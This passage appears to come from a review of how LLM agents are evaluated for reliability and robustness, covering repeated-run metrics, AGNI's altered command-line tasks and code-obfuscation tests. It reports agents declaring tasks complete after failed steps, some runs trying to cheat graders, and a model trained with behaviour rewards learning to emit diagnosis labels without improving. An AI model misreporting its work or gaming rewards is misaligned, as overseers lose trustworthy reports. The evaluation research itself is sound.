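*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reanalysed public records from Toolathlon, in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and web shops. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 286 (12.5%) succeeded every time and 1,485 (65.0%) failed every time. The other 515 (22.5%) had mixed results, with 267 succeeding once and 248 twice.

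Of the 801 pairs with at least one success, 515 (about 64%) also had a failure, so a "best of three" score would count them as successes even though the model didn't solve them consistently. But 85% of failed runs belong to the 1,485 pairs that never succeeded. Most failures on Toolathlon therefore look like agent A's, and they would remain even if a developer made every model reliable on the tasks it solved at least once. Some of those 1,485 pairs must be ones the model could occasionally solve, because a model with a true success rate of 0.2 fails all three runs about half the time.

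Bjarnason and colleagues made ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from GitHub. They paired three models with two harnesses at two settings each, for 60,000 runs. Scores from identical repetitions of the whole benchmark spread over 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points from single runs may be noise. With typical variation, an evaluator needs about nine repetitions per agent to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

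A small spread in an agent's total score can hide erratic results on individual tasks, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out on a large benchmark. If agent B ran on 500 tasks, its total score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, even though chance would decide every task. The same happened with DeepSWE-preview, a coding model. In one harness its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five.

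The study also explains how differences between runs arise. Two runs of the same model on a task in the web framework Django were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied more of the code and passed. Both runs used temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely token and should in theory produce the same output every time. In practice, small rounding differences in parallel computation are enough to change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% in the simpler harness at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at 0.

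In Vidgen and colleagues' benchmark of office work, two real agents come close to the invented case in which scores are equal but steadiness differs. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both have a pass@1 of 18.4%, but Gemini leads in the number of tasks it solved at least once, while Claude leads in the number it solved on every attempt.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. The table shows its GPT-5 results beside the others. The Toolathlon row is calculated from Lee's counts, and the last column shows what pass^k would be if all tasks were equally hard.

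| Agent and benchmark | Source | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k | (pass@1)^k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, APEX-Agents | Vidgen and colleagues | 8 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | under 0.1% |
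| Gemini 3 Pro, APEX-Agents | Vidgen and colleagues | 8 | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-5, OSWorld | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 10 | 57.6% | about 78% | about 36% | 0.4% |
| 22 models pooled, Toolathlon | Lee | 3 | 23.6% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 1.3% |

In every row pass^k is far above the last column, so these agents all resemble C rather than B. They pass some tasks almost every time, never pass others, and pass the rest only some of the time.

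How much this matters for comparing agents is less clear. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is small, and the margins of error on their pass@8 overlap. Vidgen and colleagues observe that the order of their agents barely changes as k increases, and they infer that the agents differ little in consistency. The order holds fairly well for pass^8, where Gemini 3 Flash leads as it does on pass@1, but GPT-5.2 leads on pass@8. On this benchmark, someone who chose an agent by pass@1 would have made nearly the same choice using pass^8, but would have greatly overestimated how often that agent would succeed eight times in a row.

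Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If a new setting makes an agent steady on 20 tasks and unsteady on 20 others, pass^3 stays the same. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore compare settings task by task. They count the tasks that become fully solved under a change (b) and those that stop being fully solved (c), then use McNemar's test to check whether (b − c)²/(b + c) is larger than chance would explain. A companion test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also captures partial progress, such as a task that goes from one success in three runs to two.

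The researchers used these tests to look for the causes of unsteady results. Removing randomness from the models' choice of words gave a net gain of about 20 fully solved tasks for each of two models and a net loss of 20 for another. Clearer instructions had a more uniform effect. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi 2.5 also improved. Some seemingly erratic behavior evidently comes from instructions that have several reasonable readings, only one of which the grader accepts.

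### Longer tasks and a misread variance

*Beyond pass@1* asks how success changes with the length of the task. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They planned three runs per task in each of two harnesses and completed 23,392 runs. The tasks form four equal groups by the time a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. In the plain harness, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. (The other harness let the agent keep notes, which helped none of the models on long tasks.)

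They propose four measures:

- The Reliability Decay Curve plots pass^k against task length.
- The Variance Amplification Factor divides the variance of success on long tasks by the variance on short ones.
- The Graceful Degradation Score gives partial credit for completed subtasks.
- The Meltdown Onset Point marks the step at which an agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly.

On software tasks, the partial-credit score fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, but on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, so human time is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

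The evidence about consistency is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines its decay curve using pass^k but plots pass@1, and its "reliability rank" orders the models by pass@1 on the longest tasks. These results show that agents succeed less often on long tasks, but not whether their failures are steady or erratic.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that success falls faster than it would if errors at each step were independent, but this holds only for some models at some task lengths. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task amounts to four short ones, it should have passed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the long tasks, but it passed 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks, some by a wide margin. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model passed 62.6%, compared with a predicted 29.5%. On medium tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted.

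The paper's most surprising finding is that the four strongest models have a Variance Amplification Factor between 2.37 and 2.60, while the others range from 0.26 to 1.26. The paper calls high amplification a signature of capability, arguing that strong models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on long tasks while weak models reliably fail. It even advises developers to prefer models with a high factor.

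The pattern follows from arithmetic, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. GLM-4.5 Air drops from 90.7% on shorter tasks to 72.7% on longer ones, which moves it towards the peak and multiplies p(1 − p) by 2.35. The reported factor is 2.37. Llama 3.1 8B drops from 18.2% to 4.9%, away from the peak, which predicts a factor of 0.31 against a reported 0.26. For all ten models, the prediction from the two pass rates alone falls within the paper's 95% interval. The factor therefore adds almost no information beyond the two pass rates, and a model that did equally well on short and long tasks would get a factor of only 1.

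The factor also does not measure erratic behaviour. It is defined using the variance over tasks, which is the part that comes from differences in difficulty. An agent like A that always solves the same 95% of short tasks and the same 80% of long ones would have a factor of 3.4, even though its runs never differ.

The meltdown measure has a similar weakness. It computes the entropy, or disorder, of the tool names in a window of five steps and raises an alarm when the entropy exceeds a threshold, which requires roughly four different tools in five calls. An agent that repeats the same call has an entropy of zero, so the measure can't detect the loops that the paper gives as an example of meltdown. The two models with the most alarms, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, also did best on the longest tasks. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the models' ambitious strategies, but it may only reflect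 that competent work on a long task involves many tools.

### When a single-attempt rate is enough

Pass@1 is enough when an agent tries separate tasks once each and every failure loses the same small amount. If a company gives an agent a thousand such tasks, the expected number of successes is a thousand times pass@1, so agents A, B and C would be worth the same. These conditions hold for a good deal of routine work. But when a customer depends on the same task going right every day, the right figure is pass^k.

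The defence is also weaker if the company checks each result and retries the failures. Agent B would then finish nearly every task, with an average of 1.7 attempts per task, while Agent A would finish six tasks out of ten however often it tried. The erratic agent is much more useful in this case, and only pass@k shows that advantage.

All this assumes that the check is reliable. Suppose an agent passes a hard task 2% of the time and the check wrongly accepts 5% of bad results. If the agent retries until the check accepts something, the accepted result will be wrong about 71% of the time. Retrying also can't undo some failures, such as an email sent to the wrong client.

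Retries may also raise success rates less than pass@k would imply, because a retry after a failure isn't necessarily independent of earlier attempts. An agent that has misread the task may well go on misreading it. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed GPT-5 up to five retries and told it only that it had failed, its success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%. Telling it what had gone wrong raised the rate to 73.0%, and clearer instructions with no retries gave 68.1%. GPT-5 reached 78% in ten separate runs, but the comparison is loose because the number of attempts differs.

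### Failures that recur in every run

Newer models still fail many tasks on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, three attempts at each of 97 tasks in industrial quality control. In these tasks, an early check determines whether the later analyses make sense. For instance, if inspectors can't agree on which circuit boards are faulty, charting the rate of faulty boards is pointless, and the agent should stop or take another route. Depending on the model, agents solved 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and 10% to 29% in all three attempts (pass^3), which means that they failed 63% to 77% of the tasks every time.

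On the 18 tasks that call for another route, 11 of the 13 models solved none in all three attempts, and the best solved two. In one task that called for stopping, all 13 models correctly calculated on their first attempt that the inspectors' agreement was too low, but charted the fault rate anyway.

The scoring counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the final report disregards the result. Experts reviewed 32 such failures and found that 15 of the reports left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. The other 17 contained conclusions or recommendations based on invalid evidence.

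An agent that fails the same way three times out of three may still have the capability it appears to lack. Peng and colleagues tested this possibility by adding a paragraph that told the models a justified stop would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra then made the right decision in 79% of the situations that called for stopping or rerouting, up from 23%. Its accuracy where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%, so it also stopped too often. But indiscriminate stopping can't explain the result of a follow-up with 16 pairs of situations that differed only in their data, where the average number of pairs in which it got both situations right rose from 2.3 to 10.0. Most of the other models changed much less, and 12 of the 13 still made the wrong decision more than half the time.

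GPT-6 Astra could evidently do much of what it had consistently failed to do. Repeating the original task would only have confirmed the failure, because each run would contain whatever in the instruction or environment sets the agent on the wrong course.

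## When a successful strategy loses an assumption it relied on

Repeated runs of a task all start in the same environment, so they can show that an agent performs consistently but not what its success depends on. Singh and colleagues took command-line tasks with known solutions, changed one thing in the environment that a successful run had relied on, and measured how often seven models still completed the tasks.

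### Breaking one assumption

A task (I, E, G) consists of an instruction, an environment and a grader. A successful trajectory τ relies on unstated assumptions, A(τ, E). An environmental novelty replaces E with an environment E′ in which one of these assumptions is false. The instruction and the criterion for success stay the same, and the task must remain solvable. The read-only folder is an example.

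Whether a change to the environment affects an agent depends on the agent's strategy. One task asks the agent to start a server in the background, which agents usually do with the nohup command. The altered environment contains a script that intercepts nohup and prevents it from starting the server. An agent that starts the server without nohup is unaffected.

Each agent attempts three versions of a task. The base version is (I, E, G) and the novel version is (I, E′, G). The disclosed version also uses E′, but adds a note to the instruction that describes the change. If P_base, P_novel and P_disc are the agent's pass@1 on these versions, then

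adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose the sales agent from the earlier example passes 90% of runs with an ordinary folder, 60% with a read-only one, and 81% when the instruction mentions that the folder is read-only. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and its recovery fraction is 70%.

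### How AGNI builds an altered task

Most robustness tests start from a list of disturbances, such as missing tools or renamed commands. This works less well at a command line, where agents can solve the same task in many ways and a change chosen in advance may not affect any of them. AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), the pipeline that Singh and colleagues built, therefore works backwards from successful runs. It uses GPT-5.5 for every job that requires a language model:

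1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails, because a score of zero has no room to fall.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the task, its reference solution and the eight trajectories, and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, and how commands behave.
3. For each relevant kind of assumption, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes that would break one. AGNI discards duplicates and changes that look impractical or unlikely to affect the agent.
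4. GPT-5.5 builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution for it. If the build or the solution fails, it gets one chance to repair it.
5. AGNI runs both reference solutions in the altered environment. The old one must fail and the new one must pass.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times with no hint of the change. At least one attempt must pass.
7. GPT-5.5 reads these runs step by step. AGNI rejects the variant if the change had no visible effect on successful runs, if any run passed without adapting, or if any run tried to cheat the grader.

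If the old solution still worked, the variant might not test anything. The new solution proves that the task can be solved, but its author knew about the change. The eight fresh attempts provide evidence that an agent can also solve the task by discovering the change on its own, but this evidence covers only GPT-5.5.

In one of the resulting variants, the agent must create an archive containing two log files under their plain names. In the altered environment, the TAR_OPTIONS setting puts "raw/" in front of every name, so a later command to extract error.log can't find the file. GPT-5.4-mini noticed the wrong names in two runs. In one, it suspected an inherited setting, cleared it, rebuilt the archive and passed. In the other, it reran the same archive command and stopped while the extraction was still failing.

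The evaluation uses 345 pairs of base and novel tasks. Of these, 140 (called ET-eval) come from Endless Terminals, a collection of generated command-line tasks. Another 118 come from the TB-Lite benchmark, and 87 come from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2).

### What seven models lost

All seven models used the same harness, with five runs per task and at most 32 turns per run. For each benchmark, the table shows pass@1 on the base tasks, then pass@1 on the novel tasks. The loss in brackets is the adaptation gap divided by the base score, or the share of the agent's success that was lost on the novel tasks.

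| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 (23%) | 93.2 → 71.7 (23%) | 88.8 → 79.7 (10%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 (34%) | 65.0 → 39.5 (39%) | 75.9 → 46.6 (39%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 (19%) | 83.6 → 58.3 (30%) | 73.8 → 61.4 (17%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 (17%) | 70.2 → 49.3 (30%) | 66.0 → 54.0 (18%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 (63%) | 52.7 → 17.6 (67%) | 28.0 → 13.3 (53%) |
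| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 (51%) | 48.3 → 16.6 (66%) | 40.0 → 16.6 (59%) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 (63%) | 32.4 → 10.3 (68%) | 21.1 → 6.9 (67%) |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 (37%) | 63.6 → 37.6 (41%) | 56.2 → 39.8 (29%) |

Every model does worse on every set of novel tasks. The adaptation gap in points can understate the relative decline of an agent with a low base score, because that score has little room to fall. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3 has a gap of 14 points, about half that of GPT-5.4-mini, but it loses two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini loses 39%.

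GPT-5.4-mini scores 94.5% on the ET-eval base tasks, ahead of Kimi-2.6 at 92.7%, but falls almost 13 points behind it on the novel tasks. GPT-5.4-mini loses 34% of its successes, compared with 19% for Kimi-2.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also overtakes GPT-5.4-mini on the novel tasks, and Grok-4.20 overtakes GPT-OSS-120B. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports unstable rankings among five agents in a grid game that violated their usual assumptions.

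The reversals are less widespread than these examples suggest. On TB-Lite, the seven models rank in the same order on base and novel tasks. On TB-2, the only change is that GPT-5.4-mini falls from second to fourth. In all three sets, the three weakest models on the base tasks are also the three weakest on the novel tasks. Base scores are therefore a fair guide to which agents will do poorly on novel tasks, but they can be quite wrong about a particular agent.

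To get a mix of easy and hard variants, Singh and colleagues sampled the evaluation pairs partly by how much each change had reduced the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model, Ministral-14B. This could distort GPT-5.4-mini's measured loss in a way it could not distort Kimi's. The reversal may well be real, but a random sample of variants would be better evidence for it.

### Does more reasoning help?

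The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini used high effort, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B used their defaults, and DeepSeek and Grok ran without extended reasoning. Singh and colleagues varied the setting for three models on ET-eval:

| Model | Effort | Base | Novel | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low | 85.4% | 41.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Medium | 91.4% | 53.8% | 41% |
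| GPT-5.4-mini | High | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Low | 75.0% | 22.2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medium | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | High | 84.2% | 35.3% | 58% |
| Kimi-2.6 | None | 83.0% | 65.5% | 21% |
| Kimi-2.6 | Low | 90.1% | 72.7% | 19% |
| Kimi-2.6 | Medium | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% |
| Kimi-2.6 | High | 91.8% | 70.8% | 23% |

More reasoning helps GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B considerably, and it helps them more on the novel tasks than on the base tasks. Kimi does best at medium effort and gets slightly worse at high effort.

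Differences in reasoning effort explain one of the reversals but not the other. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B reaches 35.3% on the novel tasks, almost the same as Grok's 35.5%, so Grok's advantage in the main comparison depends on the effort settings. Kimi with no reasoning still beats GPT-5.4-mini at high effort on the novel tasks (65.5% against 61.9%), even though Kimi's base score is more than 11 points lower. Kimi's advantage on the changed tasks therefore doesn't depend on a long chain of thought.

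### What the gap can't estimate

The average loss of 37% on ET-eval comes from changes selected to cause failures, so it does not measure how often ordinary changes to a computer defeat agents. AGNI keeps only changes that break the old reference solution. It also instructs GPT-5.5 to produce changes that lower the pass@1 of weaker or less careful agents, and to reject easy cases such as a moved file that one look at the folder would reveal. The sampling by difficulty also affects the average. If one in twenty ordinary changes broke an agent's strategy and the others had no effect, an agent with a gap of 30.7 points would lose about 1.5 points on average.

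To check that the changes were realistic, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how plausible each one was in practice. It gave 72% of the 345 changes a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. But GPT-5.5 had also designed the changes, and a plausible change can still be rare. The results therefore show what happens after a strategy breaks, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

GPT-5.5 was also one of the seven models tested, which could bias the comparison. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three language models each write a translation test, translate its texts and judge the results. Each model ranked first on its own test. The bias was smaller when an independent metric scored the translations, so it came partly from the tests and partly from the judging.

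AGNI avoids the second problem in its pass rates because fixed scripts decide whether a run passes. Its task changes target assumptions from GPT-5.5's own runs, which puts that model at a disadvantage. But AGNI also discards every variant that GPT-5.5 failed eight times in a row, and it doesn't do this for the other models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi score almost the same on the novel ET-eval tasks, but it is hard to say how they would compare under a neutral selection.

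The changes do at least affect the other models. Depending on the model and benchmark, 90.7% to 99.0% of runs on novel tasks used the tool, file or path that had changed. Agents avoided it in no more than 2.7% of successful runs. If the variants had worked only because of something peculiar to GPT-5.5, more of the other agents' solutions would have avoided what had changed.

### From noticing a change to revising the strategy

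To find out where runs go wrong, Singh and colleagues had a GPT-5.5 judge label each step of the novel ET-eval runs. The labels mark how far the agent has got in dealing with the change:

- **Interacted:** a command touches the changed component.
- **Observed:** the output contains specific evidence of the change.
- **Recognised:** the agent treats that evidence as unexpected.
- **Diagnosed:** the agent identifies the changed condition well enough to respond to it.
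- **Revised:** a new approach removes or avoids the obstacle.

In the archive task, a listing with "raw/" in front of the file names is evidence of the change. An agent that remarks on the wrong names has recognised the change, and one that traces them to TAR_OPTIONS has diagnosed it. An agent has revised its strategy when it clears the setting and gets an archive with the right names. In its failed run, GPT-5.4-mini recognised the change but did not diagnose it.

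GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 then diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%. Grok diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. Most of the difference between them therefore arises after the agent has seen that something is wrong. (Since GPT-5.5 ran at high effort and Grok without reasoning, some of that difference may disappear under equal settings.)

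In 40.7% of its runs, Grok retried a failed approach or tried a superficial variation that kept the same false assumption. GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8% of its runs. These repetitions are strategy breakdowns, as defined earlier.

GPT-5.4-mini was much slower than Kimi to abandon failed approaches. It repeated a failed approach in slightly fewer runs (15.2%, against 18.1% for Kimi). But after one repetition, its next step was another repetition 50% of the time, compared with 6% for Kimi. It also declared the task finished straight after a failed or incomplete step in 20% of runs, against 11% for Kimi. GPT-5.4-mini's greater persistence fits the two models' reversal on the novel tasks, but this doesn't prove that persistence caused it.

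Adapting doesn't seem to take much extra work. GPT-5.5, Kimi and DeepSeek averaged 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on novel tasks than on base tasks, while GPT-OSS-120B, Grok and Mistral averaged less than one extra turn. These counts don't depend on a judge, so they provide some independent support for the finding that weaker agents give up early.

The study also makes it possible to check whether agents do worse on novel tasks for some other reason, such as losing track of the original goal. After an agent had diagnosed the change and revised its strategy, its pass rate was close to its score on the base tasks:

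| Model | Pass rate on base tasks | Pass rate on novel tasks after diagnosis and revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 86% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 64% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 57% |

Once the obstacle is gone, the rest of the run succeeds nearly as often as usual, as one would expect if the change had left the agent's competence at the original task intact. The comparison isn't quite fair, because agents probably reach a revision more often on easier tasks.

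The link between revision and success in these figures is also partly true by definition, because the judge counts an approach as a revision only if it overcomes the obstacle. The judge also receives a description of the change and the grader's verdict. Its instructions forbid it to infer earlier stages from the verdict, but the paper reports no comparison with human labels.

It is unclear whether the judge favours GPT-5.5. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, found that all four judge models favoured agents from their own model family, GPT-5 the least. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when ten models judged unlabelled selections from a shared list of story constraints, which included none of the models' own prose. Labels that attributed a selection to the judge or to another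 model shifted the scores. The AGNI judge isn't given the name of the agent's model, but it reads the agent's reasoning, which may have a recognisable style.

Agents can also fail to act on evidence when the surprise is helpful. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a file with the complete solution in the environments of Terminal-Bench tasks. Agents came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. An agent may have good reasons to leave such a file alone, such as already having a plan or regarding its use as cheating, but these reasons don't justify repeating a command that has just failed.

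### What happens when the agent knows about the change

On ET-eval, disclosure recovered an average of 71.7% of the adaptation gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. At the average rate, a gap of 30.7 points would shrink to about 9. The added note, two to six sentences long, described the changed component and its new behavior but could not suggest a fix or an alternative tool.

So agents often know how to get around an obstacle that has just made them fail. This is good evidence that many failures on the novel tasks happen because the agent didn't use knowledge it had.

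Success with an accurate note is evidence of only some of the knowledge a task requires. In the archive task, the note has to explain that TAR_OPTIONS adds a prefix to file names. That is the whole diagnosis, so the agent only has to clear the setting. Its success shows that it can do that, but not that it could have traced the wrong names to TAR_OPTIONS by itself.

Like any hint, the note also makes planning easier, and it may just make the agent more careful. As a control, researchers could tell the agent only that something in the environment is unusual, without telling it what. If that recovered half of the gap, much of the note's benefit would come from making the agent more careful rather than from the information in it.

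Runs in which the same model succeeds without help are better evidence that it can make the diagnosis. GPT-5.4-mini traced the wrong file names to TAR_OPTIONS in one run and failed to do so in another, with no hint in either. Singh and colleagues describe seven such pairs, each with one run that adapted and one that didn't. Both runs come from the same model in six of the pairs. One of those six involves GPT-5.5, which was supposed to build a login service with a database. In the successful run, it launched the finished program, saw that an environment setting pointed to a missing file, and corrected the connection. In the failed run, it checked that the program file existed and declared the task complete.

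These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The five runs per task could show this if the paper reported how many novel tasks each model solved always, sometimes or never, but it reports only pass@1 for them.

The gap that remains after disclosure also has more than one possible cause. Some agents may be unable to handle the changed condition even when told what it is, while others may be able to handle it but make a mistake in that run.

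### Training on ordinary and altered tasks

The earlier finding about Qwen3-8B, that ordinary training raises an agent's scores but leaves it brittle, holds for one training method but less clearly for another. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares several runs of the same task and reinforces the more successful ones. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will return. Singh and colleagues used both methods on 8,000 ordinary tasks. They then used GRPO on two other sets of 8,000 tasks, each with altered environments in half the tasks. In the "unpaired" set, the altered and ordinary tasks came from different originals. The "paired" set contained 4,000 tasks, each in an ordinary and an altered version.

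| Training of Qwen3-8B | Base | Novel | Gap in points | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, half altered, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, half altered, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |

Both kinds of ordinary training widened the gap in points, but the untrained model's base score was so low that its gap could not have exceeded 36.3 points. As a share of the base score, the loss stayed at 80% with GRPO and fell to 62% with ECHO. ECHO also scored almost as high on novel tasks as GRPO with altered environments, even though ECHO's training included no altered tasks. Learning to predict the terminal's responses may help an agent notice when a response is wrong, but ECHO also raised the base score, and the experiment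 doesn't isolate the reason.

GRPO on altered tasks narrowed the gap and reduced the relative loss to about half. The larger Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern. It scored 24.6% on novel tasks after GRPO on ordinary tasks and 35.5% after GRPO on paired ones, while its base score rose only from 65.3% to 67.1%. The 8B model's score on novel TB-Lite tasks nearly doubled, from 2.7% to 5.0%, but it still failed 19 times out of 20.

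AGNI produced all the altered tasks for both training and testing. The test tasks were new to the models, but they may share design patterns with the training tasks, since GPT-5.5 created both. A test with changes from another source, such as real software updates, would show whether the models have learned to adapt in general or only to the kinds of change that AGNI produces.

Singh and colleagues also tried to teach the stages of adaptation directly by requiring the model to label each command with its purpose: execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. With paired training, this raised the score on novel tasks from 29.5% to 37.9% and the base score from 59.8% to 64.3%. The rewards in this version still depended only on whether the agent completed the task.

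Adding rewards for the behaviour itself worked less well. One version rewarded new fixes that followed a failed command and a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. The model learned to produce those labels, which appeared within two commands of a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and the score on novel tasks dropped to 25.1%. Another version rewarded a final check of the work, which raised the share of runs with such a check from 49.4% to 87.3% but left the score practically unchanged at 38.0%. Successful agents diagnose problems and check their work more often, but a model can learn to imitate both behaviours without getting better at either.

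## Which small changes agents withstand and which defeat them

AGNI's results cover small changes that were selected for the damage they do, so they don't show how agents cope with other small changes. For some kinds of change, the evidence supports the common view that even capable agents are brittle, and that rewording a request or renaming a column can turn a success into a failure. For other kinds, the evidence contradicts that view.

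### When a change is minor

A tester can vary a task in four ways, shown here with the sales task:

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Wording of the instruction | The user types "q2 totals by region pls, minus refunds" |
| Form of the data or code | The column refund_amount becomes refundAmt |
| Tool faults | A query times out but works on the second try |
| Content returned during the run | A note in the database wrongly claims that the order amounts already exclude refunds |

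A change is minor if the goal stays the same, the same core method still works, and the agent needs little extra work. Renaming a column meets all three conditions. Encrypting the orders doesn't, because the agent needs another method to read them. Deleting "second-quarter" from the instruction isn't minor either, since the agent can't know which period the user wants unless it asks. The false note about refunds is a borderline case. The usual query still gives the right totals, but the agent has to distrust a source it would normally have good reason to believe.

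The easiest test to overlook is whether a change adds work for the agent, because a change that a tester makes in a second may take an agent a long time to undo. To check, an evaluator can compare the number of tool calls or tokens in successful runs on the original and changed tasks.

### How chance can look like fragility

Suppose an agent has a 0.6 chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and a variation has no effect, so its chance on every variant is also 0.6. An evaluator runs each version once. On average, the results are:

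| | Passes variant | Fails variant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes base task | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Fails base task | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The agent passed 60 of the 100 tasks both before and after the change, although 24 tasks went from pass to fail and another 24 went from fail to pass. An evaluator who looks only at the 60 tasks that the agent passed before the change may report that a trivial variation made it fail 40% of them. Someone who looked only at the 40 initial failures could claim just as plausibly that the variation had made 24 of them solvable.

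The choice of tasks can cause the same mistake. If the evaluator keeps only tasks that the agent has already passed, the base score starts at 100% and can only fall. To avoid this, the evaluator should run the base version again after choosing the tasks and compare the variant with the new runs.

Counting changes in both directions shows that the average stayed the same, but not why individual results changed. An agent that always passes the same 60 base tasks and always fails the other 40 would produce exactly the counts in the table if a variation broke 24 of the 60 and made 24 of the 40 solvable. Running each version repeatedly can distinguish such effects from chance variation between runs.

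Running each version several times also reduces the noise. With one run per version, the difference between the two scores in this example has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a 10-point drop could easily be luck. With five runs per version, the standard deviation is about 3 points.

### Code that looks different and does the same thing

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment on how agents handle changes to a program's form. They took 16 exercises from two cybersecurity benchmarks, in which an agent receives a small Python program and must recover a secret string. Their software generated 23 versions of each program that look different but behave identically, and ran the known solution on each version to confirm that it still worked.

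They tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs on each version and a limit of 200,000 tokens per run. That makes almost 25,000 runs, with 1,040 behind each success rate:

| Change to the program | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Meaningless or misleading comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% |
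| Redundant loops | 88.5% |
| Comments, conditions, functions and loops together | 64.0% |
| The same four, plus new names | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation, alone or with other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

The score on the originals is high partly because Honarvar and colleagues chose exercises that several earlier models could solve reliably. They then measured the originals again with the models under study, which avoids the selection problem described above.

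Apart from the loops, each change on its own lowered performance by less than four points. Renaming everything lowered it by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the agents did not rely on recognising familiar programs by the names in them. They also cannot simply have memorised the secret strings, because they could then have submitted them however unreadable the program was.

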